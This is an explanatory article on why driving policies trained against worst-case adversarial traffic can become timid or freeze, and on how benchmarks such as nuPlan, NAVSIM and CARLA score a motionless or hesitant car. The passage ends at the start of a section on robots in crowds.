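# Over-conservatism and freezing in driving policies trained against worst-case traffic

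## What is worst-case training, and when is a careful driver too careful?

An automated car is over-conservative, or timid, when its caution slows its progress without a matching gain in safety in the traffic it actually meets. It might refuse a merge that most drivers would take, or brake for no reason. In the extreme case, called freezing, it stops or hesitates even though there is a safe way forward. Timidity can have several causes. One suspected cause is a training method in which the car learns to drive in simulation against other road users that are rewarded in training for making it fail. Companies that run driverless cars publish little about how they train them, so most of the evidence about this cause comes from simulators.

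### Policies, rewards and recorded traffic

Worst-case training is applied to a driving policy, a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to steering, throttle and braking. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a training system with a typical research set-up. Its policy receives the car's own speed, steering and heading, the direction of the route, and readings from a simulated laser scanner with 30 beams and a range of 50 metres. It outputs a control command ten times a second.

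Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. After every step the simulator issues a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. ADV-0 gives one point per metre of progress, a bonus of 0.1 times the current speed at each step, and 10 points for arriving. It deducts 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and either one ends the episode. The return is the sum of these rewards and penalties over an episode. (Most algorithms also discount later rewards a little, by a factor γ per step.) A crash therefore cancels the progress reward for ten metres of road and forfeits whatever the car would still have collected. The designer chooses these numbers, and they strongly affect whether hanging back earns a higher return.

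ADV-0 uses 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recorded on real streets. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a car that pulls out may be hit by a driver who would have braked in real life. Some simulators instead give the other road users a simple driver model that reacts. Both are forms of closed-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle has to deal with the results of its own actions. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) contrast this with open-loop evaluation, which only checks how closely a policy imitates a recorded expert. Hesitation barely affects an open-loop score, because a lost second doesn't change what follows. The researchers also found a flaw in closed-loop scoring, where one widely used comfort measure rewards a car for standing still.

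### Why anyone trains against the worst case

Recorded traffic contains very few dangerous moments. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this rarity makes learning difficult. At each update, the algorithm sums over a batch of samples to estimate how to change the policy's parameters. If only the dangerous moments carry information about safety, and only one sample in a thousand is dangerous, then under their assumptions, leaving the uneventful samples out of the sum cuts the variance of the estimate at least a thousandfold. Including those samples adds noise that hides the useful signal. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy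 encounters fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

Researchers therefore create dangerous situations for training, mostly by building on a method from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots while a second learned policy, the adversary, pushed them with forces chosen to lower their reward. The two policies took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trained. On average, these robots outperformed conventionally trained ones even when nothing pushed them, so adversarial training does not have to worsen ordinary performance. Pinto and colleagues also warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

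On the road, the adversary controls traffic. The aim, in words, is to find the policy that collects the highest return when the traffic is the worst possible traffic for that very policy. In symbols:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,P_\psi),\qquad J(\pi_\theta,P_\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the driving policy with parameters θ, and P_ψ describes how the scene unfolds when it includes an adversary with parameters ψ. R is the reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. In this minimax objective, the minimum selects the traffic that gives each policy its lowest expected return, and the maximum then selects the policy whose lowest expected return is highest.

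The worst-case training objective does not include how often such traffic occurs. The only restraint is Ψ, the set of behaviours the designer permits. If Ψ includes a lorry that swerves across three lanes whenever the ego vehicle comes near, the policy trains for that lorry, however rare such lorries are.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) state the same objective but observe that, in practice, most traffic generators simply maximise the chance of a collision. Some of the resulting scenes are unsolvable, meaning that no action of the ego vehicle avoids the crash. Mei and colleagues partly blame these scenes for over-conservative driving.

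### One round of training

ADV-0 follows the formula more closely than most, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes its loop in enough detail to follow a single round.

The round begins with the driving policy held fixed. The system takes a batch of recorded scenes and selects one vehicle in each to turn hostile. A generator, a network already trained to predict plausible vehicle movements, proposes 32 future paths for that vehicle. Simulating every path would take too long, so the system overlays each one on up to five of the ego vehicle's recent drives through the same scene and estimates the resulting return, which is the ego vehicle's progress until the two outlines overlap, minus the crash penalty. This is only an estimate because the ego vehicle in those old drives does not react to the new path. The system then pairs clearly different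 paths and adjusts the generator to make the one with the lower return for the ego vehicle more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original generator keeps the movements plausible.

Now the generator stays fixed and the policy learns. In a fresh scene the generator again proposes its paths, and the system draws one at random, with probability

$$\Pr(k)\;\propto\;\exp(-\hat J_k/\tau)$$

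where Ĵ_k is the estimated return of the ego vehicle against path k. The number τ is the adversary temperature. Take two paths whose estimated returns differ by half a point. At τ = 0.1 the system draws the harsher one about 150 times as often as the milder one; at τ = 5 the ratio is only about 1.1. As τ approaches zero the system always takes the worst case, while a larger τ leaves more of the ordinary variety of traffic in place. The policy drives the scene, its rewards feed the update of its parameters, and the drive joins the store of recent drives. After a set number of steps the generator gets another turn, this time against a better driver.

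A million steps of this training took about six hours on two graphics cards. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that regenerating the traffic is meant to target the policy's current weaknesses and stop it from overfitting to a fixed set of scenes.

### When caution is too much

"Too cautious" needs a definition that does not depend on anyone's patience. A usable one compares policies. Policy π is too cautious if some other policy π′ makes more progress at no greater risk in the traffic the car will meet:

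$$G(\pi')>G(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad C(\pi')\le C(\pi)$$

G is expected progress and C is expected harm to everyone on the road, including the driver behind, with both expectations taken over that real traffic. The policy must lose progress because it holds back, since a clumsy policy that crashes early also makes little progress and causes more harm. π′ must also use the same sensors as the policy being judged, because any policy would look timid compared with one that could see around corners.

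This definition and the minimax objective refer to different traffic, so a policy can be the best possible response to its training opponents and still be too cautious on the street. This difference is the reason for concern, but it shows only that training could produce overly cautious policies, not how often it does.

This type of comparison is called Pareto dominance. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to recorded automated driving, scoring each moment for safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 0.23% of moments were not dominated by any other. Those moments averaged 0.92 for safety, against 0.76 for the rest, and 0.94 for efficiency, against 0.80, so safety and progress can evidently go together. But the moments come from different situations, and a quiet road makes both easy, so a low score doesn't prove that the car had a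 better option at that moment.

By this definition, a car that habitually declines to merge into ample gaps is clearly too careful, because a policy that accepts gaps of that size saves time and adds practically no risk. One missed gap proves little, since the definition applies to a policy's behavior over all the gaps it will face.

Merging into a doubtful gap saves time but adds some risk compared with waiting, so neither policy is better on both counts. Two sensible designers could disagree about which to prefer without either being wrong. The exception is where waiting is itself dangerous, such as at the end of a slip road with fast traffic coming up behind.

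Whether to brake for a car that might cut in depends almost entirely on how often cars in that position do. Easing off early is worthwhile if one in three cuts in, but if only one in ten thousand does, braking hard every time slows the trip needlessly and risks a rear-end collision. An adversarial traffic generator favours the paths that do damage, so the neighbouring car cuts in far more often in training than it would on the road.

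A car that stops permanently in the middle of a junction is an obstacle, so a policy that clears the junction can be both faster and safer. But a car that waits for ever at the line of a quiet side road runs almost no risk, while every policy that moves runs some, so under a strict reading of the definition, it is not too careful. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that putting zero risk first could mean no movement at all. Such cases require the looser wording, "no matching gain in safety", and somebody must decide how much delay a small gain in safety is worth. In robotics, the problem of machines that find every path too risky and stand still is called the freezing robot problem.

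Worst-case assumptions reduced progress in a small experiment in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), where two small vehicles had to travel as a pair among cones. When each vehicle planned on its partner doing the worst thing available, their progress score fell by 0.054 (±0.034), and they stalled an average of 0.42 times on anticlockwise runs, compared with 0.08 without that assumption. The paper attributes this to hesitation, which is what worst-case planning should produce. A different rule, under which each vehicle expected the other to take a contested gap, also caused stalls, because both gave way. This second rule seemed to reduce contact with the cones, but the paper does not count that as safety, since a stopped vehicle does not hit a cone. The worst-case assumption was in the planning rule rather than the training traffic,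 so the experiment supports only by analogy the idea that worst-case training reduces progress.

### Stops that have other causes

Much cautious driving is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that absolute safety is impossible, because a car hemmed in on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. They ask instead that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They also want to rule out overly defensive driving, which they say confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. The engineering body IEEE draws a similar line in its standard 2846, on what automated cars should assume about other road users. In its *Overview of P2846* (2022), IEEE asks whether a human driver would assume that a pedestrian near the road might leap sideways into traffic at any moment, or would consider what is reasonably foreseeable. Slowing down for foreseeable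 behaviour is defensive driving, including under the definition above, because a faster policy would run a greater risk in real traffic. What counts as foreseeable is a matter of judgement, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the settings of their own model to discussion with regulators.

A car may also stop because something has broken, or because its software has called a remote operator and is waiting for an answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes sound decisions when everything works. Timidity is a problem of nominal safety. A bystander can't distinguish a timid stop from one caused by a fault without the car's internal records. A car that calls for help at every parked van has no fault, but its low threshold for calling is a form of timidity. Liu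 and Feng note that a small error in predicting where a pedestrian is heading can also raise a false alarm and lead to an overly cautious decision, whatever traffic the policy trained against.

Imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded driving with no reward and no adversary, can produce a failure that looks like excessive caution. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named it the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In the training data, a car that is stationary (at a red light, say) is nearly always still stationary an instant later. The policy learns the correlation between low speed and no throttle, so it has trouble starting again once it has stopped. As Codevilla and colleagues added training data, a larger share of test episodes failed after the car had stood for at least eight seconds without using the throttle. Making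 the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still class this family of errors as a standing hazard of imitation learning. Removing the other traffic would be a rough way to distinguish the inertia problem from excessive caution, because a cautious car should then set off, while a car with the inertia problem may well stay where it is.

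Codevilla and colleagues also trained two policies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. One crashed more. The other finished more of its routes, but it also ran out of time more often and tended to stop a lot even when there was no hazard. Neither was trained against adversarial traffic. Showing that adversarial traffic makes a policy timid therefore requires comparing it with a policy trained without such traffic, using several training runs of each.

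## How do progress and comfort measures reveal timidity, and how do they hide it?

To show that one policy is more timid than another, a researcher needs a measure of progress and a measure of harm, and simulators supply many of both. Timidity usually shows in how far the car gets, how fast it goes, how long it waits and how it brakes. But nearly all of these signs can have other causes, and one of the best-known composite scores would give more than half of the available points to a car that never moves.

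### What each measure picks up

Route completion, the share of the planned route that the car covers before the episode ends, drops when a car freezes. It also drops when a car crashes early or runs off the road, so a low figure means little without a crash rate. A high figure can hide a lot of hesitation, because a car that waits 20 seconds too long at every junction and still arrives before time runs out has completed 100% of its route. The time limit determines how much a car can hesitate before its score drops. In the nine-second scenes that ADV-0 uses, a three-second pause can noticeably reduce route completion, whereas on a long route with a generous limit it has no effect.

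Average speed reveals a car that takes too long to arrive. Red lights and queues also lower it, whatever the policy, so it is only useful for comparing policies on the same roads in the same traffic. Even then, a car that rushes between junctions and freezes at each one can have the same average as a car that drives steadily. Some speed measures also don't distinguish driving too slowly from driving too fast. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* scores planners (systems that output a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller then follows) and deducts points for any deviation from 10 metres per second, whether the car is slower or faster.

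Timeouts are a more direct measure. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, tested policies at a simulated intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. They count a car as successful only if it gets through the difficult stretch before the episode runs out of steps, and as safe if it avoids collisions, stays on the road and on its route, and keeps out of the wrong lane. As they point out, a car still sitting in the intersection at the end is safe but hasn't succeeded. Subtracting the success rate from the safety rate therefore gives roughly the share of cars that stayed safe but didn't get through in time. For example, if 95% were safe and 80% succeeded, about 15% were stuck. The figure doesn't explain why they were stuck, because two cars yielding to each other, a policy with the inertia problem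 and a policy that treats every gap as unsafe all produce the same timeout.

The time a car takes to merge and the size of the gap it accepts come closest to measuring what another driver would call timidity. A gap is the time in seconds between two successive vehicles in the lane the car wants to enter. A car that never merges has no merging time and no accepted gap, so if the averages cover only completed merges, a policy that freezes in all its hard cases will look decisive. Researchers can correct for this by recording every gap, including the ones the car refuses, and by treating an unfinished merge as having taken at least the whole episode. They can then plot the share of gaps accepted against gap size, with a curve for human drivers on the same chart. Traffic speed has to be the same for both curves, because a four-second gap in fast traffic is not equivalent to a four-second gap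 in a car park.

A count of hard-braking events doesn't show on its own whether a policy is timid. A common approach is to count the moments when deceleration passes a threshold; ADV-0's tests use 4 metres per second squared to pick violent scenes out of recorded traffic. A policy that brakes for imaginary hazards will have a high count, but so will a competent policy in dangerous traffic. A low count might mean smooth driving, or it might mean the car drives so slowly that it never needs to brake hard. Interpreting the count therefore requires knowing whether the braking was necessary. ADV-0's tests also record the share of time in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 6 metres per second squared. Combining the two measures would be simple, and hard braking when almost none was required is good evidence of timidity.

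Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reveals hesitation when a car repeatedly starts and stops, which passengers feel in their necks. But a car that eases to a halt and stays there produces almost no jerk, so the measure misses freezing.

### What a motionless car scores

A stationary car has zero acceleration, jerk and rate of turn, so it satisfies any upper limit on discomfort. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found, for example, that a widely used comfort measure rewards standing still. The stationary car also does well on safety, because it doesn't leave the road, exceed the speed limit, run a red light or drift into oncoming traffic. Time to collision projects each road user's current motion in a straight line, and under that projection a stationary car won't hit anything, although another road user may hit it. Only progress counts against the car, so its overall score depends on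 how the benchmark combines progress with the other measures.

Consider first nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, which tests planners in 15-second scenes. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out its closed-loop score, which amounts to

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{MP}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+4\,\text{SC}+2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

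If any of the four factors in front is zero, the whole score is zero. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and ½ if it hits an object such as a traffic cone. DAC requires the car to stay on drivable ground, and DDC requires it to stay out of oncoming traffic. MP, for "making progress", is 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance in the recording. Inside the fraction, TTC is 1 if the time to collision always stays above 0.95 seconds, and EP is the car's progress as a share of the human's, capped at 1. SC measures how well the car keeps to the speed limit. C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within limits.

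The motionless car fails MP and scores zero, as it should. Without that gate, it would score 11 of the 16 points, or 0.69. But the gate has no effect once a car covers 20% of the human's distance. A car that covers exactly 20% and does everything else perfectly scores 0.75, and one that covers half scores 0.84.

NAVSIM, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, has no such gate. It gives the policy camera images and other sensor data from a recorded scene, asks for a path for the next four seconds, and simulates the car following that path in log replay. NAVSIM's *The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS)* gives the original formula:

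$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

A car that starts at rest and never moves scores 7/12, or about 0.58, if it passes both gates. A moving car has to brake first, and if it brakes hard enough to lose the comfort points, it scores 5/12, or about 0.42.

The score probably lacks a minimum-progress test because of where its formula came from. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition and used a similar formula to choose between its own candidate paths. The planner had to leave out the test because a car on the road can't know how far a human would have driven. A benchmark that has the human recording could have restored it.

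In 2025 the benchmark acquired an extended score, now common in papers on end-to-end driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

TLC measures whether the car obeys traffic lights. A car fails lane keeping (LK) if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. History comfort (HC) joins 1.5 seconds of the human's recorded driving to the start of the planned path and checks that the ride is comfortable across the join. Extended comfort (EC) checks that successive plans agree. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same weights.

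A motionless car now keeps 11/16, or 0.69, which is more than before, because the extension added several measures that a stationary car satisfies perfectly. For example, two successive plans to stay put are identical, so EC is perfect. HC is a partial exception, because a moving car that stops abruptly will fail it. Cao and colleagues also intended LK to discourage hesitant, half-finished lane changes, so it can penalize some hesitation, but a car that never attempts the lane change passes.

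The extended score includes a filter that reduces the advantage of timid driving. If the human driver failed a term in the recording, the benchmark gives every policy full marks for that term. Cao and colleagues describe a narrow turn past a parked car, in which normal driving brings the time to collision below the threshold. Without the filter, a car that drove like the human would lose the five points for time to collision, and one that did not make the turn would lose the five for progress, so both could score 11/16.

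The full test has two stages, an opening scene followed by artificial scenes that show the street from places the car might have reached. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the final score is the opening score multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-up scores. A car that stands still throughout therefore gets 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.47. Multiplication lowers every imperfect score, but it also widens the gap between a motionless car and a perfect one.

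Anyone comparing these scores across papers needs to check which version each one uses. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the human filter. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier paper used the same name for a score with different weights. According to *Latent-WAM++* (2026), EC is also omitted where it can't be computed and the other weights are scaled up to compensate, which would give our motionless car 9/14, or 0.64.

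The leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, calculates a driving score by multiplying route completion by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. The penalties have changed between versions, but a car that completes none of its route scores zero in all of them. A slow car that eventually arrives still gets full route completion, so newer versions also penalise cars that drive much more slowly than the traffic around them.

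Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes in CARLA, reports efficiency and comfort separately from the driving score. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles, and comfort is based on how much of the drive stays within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. A motionless car scores zero for efficiency and full marks for comfort, so the two scores are informative when read together. However, the efficiency score can understate timidity, because a timid car that holds up the vehicles around it also lowers the speed it is compared with.

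| Score (maximum 1) | Motionless car | Car covering half the reference distance | How progress enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan closed-loop score | 0 | 0.84 | Gate at 20%, then 5 points of 16 |
| NAVSIM, original | 0.58 | 0.79 | 5 points of 12 |
| NAVSIM, extended, one stage | 0.69 | 0.84 | 5 points of 16 |
| NAVSIM, extended, two stages | 0.47 | 0.71 | 5 points of 16 in each stage |
| CARLA driving score | 0 | 0.50 at most | Multiplies everything else |

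The table assumes that the car does everything else perfectly. The middle column is arguably more worrying, because hardly anyone would submit a policy that never moves, but a policy that makes half the progress it should could score 0.84 and look respectable.

These scores give a frozen car a mediocre mark when it should get a very poor one, but maximising them is still more likely to make a planner reckless than timid. Suppose a planner must choose between staying put and going, where going means full progress but a probability p of a crash that scores zero. Under NAVSIM's original formula, going has an expected score of 1 − p and staying scores 7/12, so a planner that maximises its score should go whenever the risk of a crash is below about 42%. Under the extended formula, in one stage, the limit is 31%, and no passenger would accept either risk.

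Progress scores also depend on the reference distance. nuPlan compares the car's progress with that of the human driver in the recording. Dauner and colleagues found that their best planner made only 90–92% of human progress, which they attributed partly to the human drivers often breaking the speed limit. NAVSIM instead compares the car's progress with the most that PDM-Closed could safely make on any of its candidate paths. By that measure, human drivers scored only 88% on the benchmark's training scenes. A shortfall of about 10% is therefore not a sign of timidity on either benchmark.

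Four seconds is also too short to distinguish a sensible pause from the start of a permanent stall, and NAVSIM's policy commits to its path once, so it never has to decide again whether to set off. The follow-up scenes reduce this limitation but don't remove it. NAVSIM's choice of scenes also helps, because it excludes those in which simply holding the current speed scores above 0.80. For a car at rest, holding the current speed means standing still, so the filter should remove most scenes where waiting was right and keep those where the car should have set off.

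### How fewer crashes can look like more progress

In many simulators, including the one ADV-0 uses, a crash ends the episode. The car then makes no more progress, which mixes safety into every measure that depends on distance. If a policy crashes in a share p of its episodes, covers an average share f of the route before those crashes, and covers an average share g in all other episodes, then

$$\text{average route completion}=(1-p)\,g+p\,f$$

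Suppose a brisk policy crashes in 30% of episodes, on average 40% of the way along the route, and covers 95% of the route in the rest. Its average route completion is 0.785. A slower policy that crashes in only 10% of episodes, also 40% of the way along, and covers 85% of the route in the rest averages 0.805, even though it makes less progress when neither policy crashes. A paper that reported only the averages could fairly claim that the slower policy improved both safety and progress, and readers could not tell that it had become more timid.

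The improvement is real, since arriving late is better than crashing. But higher average route completion alone can't show that a policy isn't timid. To show that, a paper has to report g, the progress in crash-free episodes. The main comparison of trained policies in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives route completion, crash rate, return and a safety cost, but not timeouts or crash-free progress.

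Even g can favor a reckless policy over a careful one. The reckless policy crashes in the hard scenes, so its crash-free episodes are mostly easy ones, in which any policy would make good progress, while the careful policy also gets through some of the hard scenes, which lower its average. A fairer comparison uses only the scenes that both policies finished without crashing.

A policy that stops crashing may time out more often without having become more hesitant, because a car that has already crashed can't run out of time. Hard braking counted per episode can also rise just because the episodes are longer. Counting it per kilometre is better, but a car that hardly moves can have a very high rate after braking hard once, and a car that doesn't move at all has no defined rate.

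### Who gets the blame, and who gives way

A car that brakes for no reason may cause the driver behind to run into it, but the collision rule in nuPlan and NAVSIM doesn't penalise the car for this. Both benchmarks count a collision against the ego vehicle only if it hits something stationary, hits something with its front, or is struck on the side while in an intersection or across more than one lane. The time-to-collision check also ignores vehicles behind. A needless stop in front of a lorry can therefore leave the car with a perfect safety score, and a perfect comfort score too if it stops gently enough.

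The designers had a good reason for this rule. As Dauner and colleagues explain for nuPlan, the other vehicles mostly don't react. If the ego vehicle is a few metres further back than the recorded car was, the vehicle behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. Penalising the policy for that collision would punish it for a defect of the simulator. But the rule also excuses collisions that hesitation would cause among real drivers, and log replay gives no way to distinguish the two. ADV-0's reward penalises every collision, whoever was to blame.

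Log replay distorts the results of bold cars too, because many merges depend on another driver slowing a little, and a replayed vehicle never slows in response. Under the fault rule in nuPlan and NAVSIM, a merging car is not at fault if the replayed vehicle hits it from behind, but it is at fault if it is hit from the side while between lanes. In the second case, a merge that would have worked on the street counts as an at-fault crash, while a car that stayed in its lane has none. A policy trained in log replay also learns that other drivers never give way, even without an adversary. That could make even the baseline policy timid, in which case comparing against it would understate any timidity that adversarial training adds.

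nuPlan also offers a reactive mode. In Motional's *2023 nuplan challenge*, the company that organised the competition explains that the other vehicles then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. This avoids the false collisions, although everything other than vehicles still follows the recording. For Dauner and colleagues' best planner the change hardly mattered: its progress was 90% of the human's in reactive traffic and 92% in log replay, with the same collision score.

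The kind of traffic mattered more in ADV-0's tests on dangerous recorded scenes. On the same scenes, the policy's smallest time to collision averaged 1.53 seconds in log replay and 0.99 seconds in reactive traffic. The policy was the same in both, so the one-third drop doesn't show that it was less cautious. The safety margin depends on both the car and the traffic around it, so a figure from one kind of traffic can't stand in for a figure from the other.

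A policy might look slow in simple reactive traffic merely because every vehicle is slow. Zhang and colleagues observe that traffic under the Intelligent Driver Model tends to stop and start as the number of vehicles grows, which slows the whole flow. They instead train the other vehicles as well and give each one a different degree of regard for others. Each driver's own reward is weighted by cos c and the average reward of the other drivers by sin c, where c is an angle between 0° and 90°. At 0° the driver cares only about itself, and at 90° only about everyone else. This traffic includes some drivers who make room and some who don't, which is roughly what a merging car meets in a city.

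### Tests that would identify timidity

A convincing test for timidity would start with ordinary reactive traffic with a variety of drivers. Backing away from a hostile car may be the right response, so doing so in hostile traffic doesn't show that a policy is too timid. The adversarially trained policy and its baseline should drive the same scenes, which neither saw in training.

Human drivers are the natural standard, but a recorded human drive has an unfair advantage because the traffic in the recording was reacting to that driver. When nuPlan replays the human's drive, the drive scores 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, partly because every driver who gave way to that person gives way again at the right moment. A policy that does anything different loses this benefit. People driving in the same simulator, with the same reactive traffic, would make a fairer baseline. If that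 isn't possible, the gaps that people accept on real roads would still be useful.

Testing the measures on a driver known to be timid would also be useful. In the study that checked NAVSIM's score against longer simulations, Dauner and colleagues included a deliberately passive version of the Intelligent Driver Model, with a target speed of 8 metres per second, a five-metre gap to the car in front and three seconds of headway. They also included an aggressive version with a target speed of 15 metres per second and a gap of ten centimetres. If a proposed measure of timidity can't separate those two, it won't detect subtler timidity in a neural network.

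Every episode should go into exactly one category: the car arrived, caused a crash, was struck by someone else, left the road or ran out of time. Separate categories show whether timeouts rose as crashes fell, and they keep rear-end collisions visible without assigning fault for them.

Finally, the evaluation should plot each policy's progress against its collision rate, counting all collisions. A policy that crashes at least as often as another and makes less progress because it holds back is too cautious by the definition given earlier. More often, the adversarially trained policy will probably be both slower and safer than the baseline, and two points can't show whether the added safety was worth the delay. Training the baseline several times, with a larger crash penalty each time, gives a curve of progress against safety for comparison. If the adversarially trained policy falls below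 that curve, raising the baseline's crash penalty would have given the same safety with less delay.

A chart like this needs many test episodes. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 for each figure they report. Even with that many, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes would crash about 20 times and one that crashes in 0.8% about 16 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

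## What is the freezing robot problem, and does it carry over to roads?

The freezing robot problem comes from research on robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how, in a dense enough crowd, a robot's planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Usually there is a safe way through, and people in the same crowd find it. Trautman and Krause argued that the robot freezes because its planner ignores people's willingness to make room. Worst-case training assumes even worse of other road users, so the same explanation may apply to cars.

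### Why better prediction doesn't unfreeze the robot

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the full argument. The robot observes the people around it, predicts where each will walk, and looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the length of the path plus penalties for collisions. It takes the first step, observes again and makes a new plan. At each step it minimises

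$$J(f^{R})=\int c(f^{R},f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\;p(f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z)\;df$$

Here f^R is the robot's path, f^1 to f^n are the paths of the n people, c is the cost, and z is everything the robot has observed. The forecast p does not contain f^R, so the people in it walk the same way whatever the robot does. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls this architecture "predict-then-act" and finds it in nearly every study before 2010.

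An obvious possible cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will walk. Suppose the robot's estimate of a walker's velocity could be off by 0.3 metres per second in any direction. The possible error in the walker's predicted position grows from 30 centimetres after one second to 1.5 metres after five. The robot then has to avoid a circle three metres wide for each person, and a few dozen such circles cover a room. Trautman calls this an uncertainty explosion. Other researchers had tried to limit it by modelling how individuals walk more accurately, or by holding the uncertainty at a small fixed value because the robot would replan as it got closer. Both approaches work if the crowd is sparse enough.

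Trautman then supposes that the robot knows everyone's future path exactly. The integral reduces to the cost of a path through n fixed paths. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so the lowest cost keeps rising as the crowd grows. Adding the uncertainty back can only raise it further. For example, if two people walk towards the robot side by side, a perfect forecast of each predicts that they will stay that way, so the robot goes around them both, although they would have parted to let it through.

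The forecast in this argument is perfect only if the robot doesn't affect the people around it. That assumption is unrealistic in a cafeteria, but it holds exactly in log replay, where other road users repeat their recorded movements. The argument also shows only that every path scores badly. Whether the robot then stops, dithers or squeezes along a wall depends on the planner.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

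Trautman's remedy, called interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path jointly. He rejects another remedy, which predicts how people respond to each path the robot might take and assumes they always give way, because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are walking paths. Each person gets one, based on their movements so far, a likely destination and patterns learned from recorded pedestrians. The robot gets one too, which favours paths that lead to its goal. The method multiplies these separate distributions together and then multiplies the result by an interaction term ψ:

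$$p(f^{R},f\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^{R},f)\prod_{i=R}^{n}p(f^{i}\mid z^{i}),\qquad \psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^{2}/2h^{2}}\right)$$

In these formulas, f is all the people's paths together, d_ij(τ) is the distance between i and j at time τ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter h sets how much space people keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they keep it. If α is 0.99, ψ reduces the weight of any set of paths in which two people are in the same place at the same time by at least 99%. When everyone stays well apart, ψ is close to 1 and barely changes the weight.

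In the earlier example of two people walking shoulder to shoulder, they and the robot collide if everyone goes straight ahead, so ψ makes that outcome very improbable. A wide detour avoids the collision but is an unlikely path for a robot heading for its goal. If each walker shifts a little and the robot passes between them, nobody collides and all three paths are only slightly unusual, so this can be the most probable outcome. The robot takes the first step of its path in that outcome and then repeats the calculation.

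If one of the walkers doesn't move aside, each new observation makes it more likely that the walker will keep going straight. Eventually this evidence outweighs the robot's initial expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around the walker if it still has enough time and space to change course.

The interaction term is written by hand and depends only on distance. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) object in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that such functions capture only simple interactions and fail in complex crowds, so they model the joint distribution of everyone's paths without a hand-written function.

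### A robot in a cafeteria

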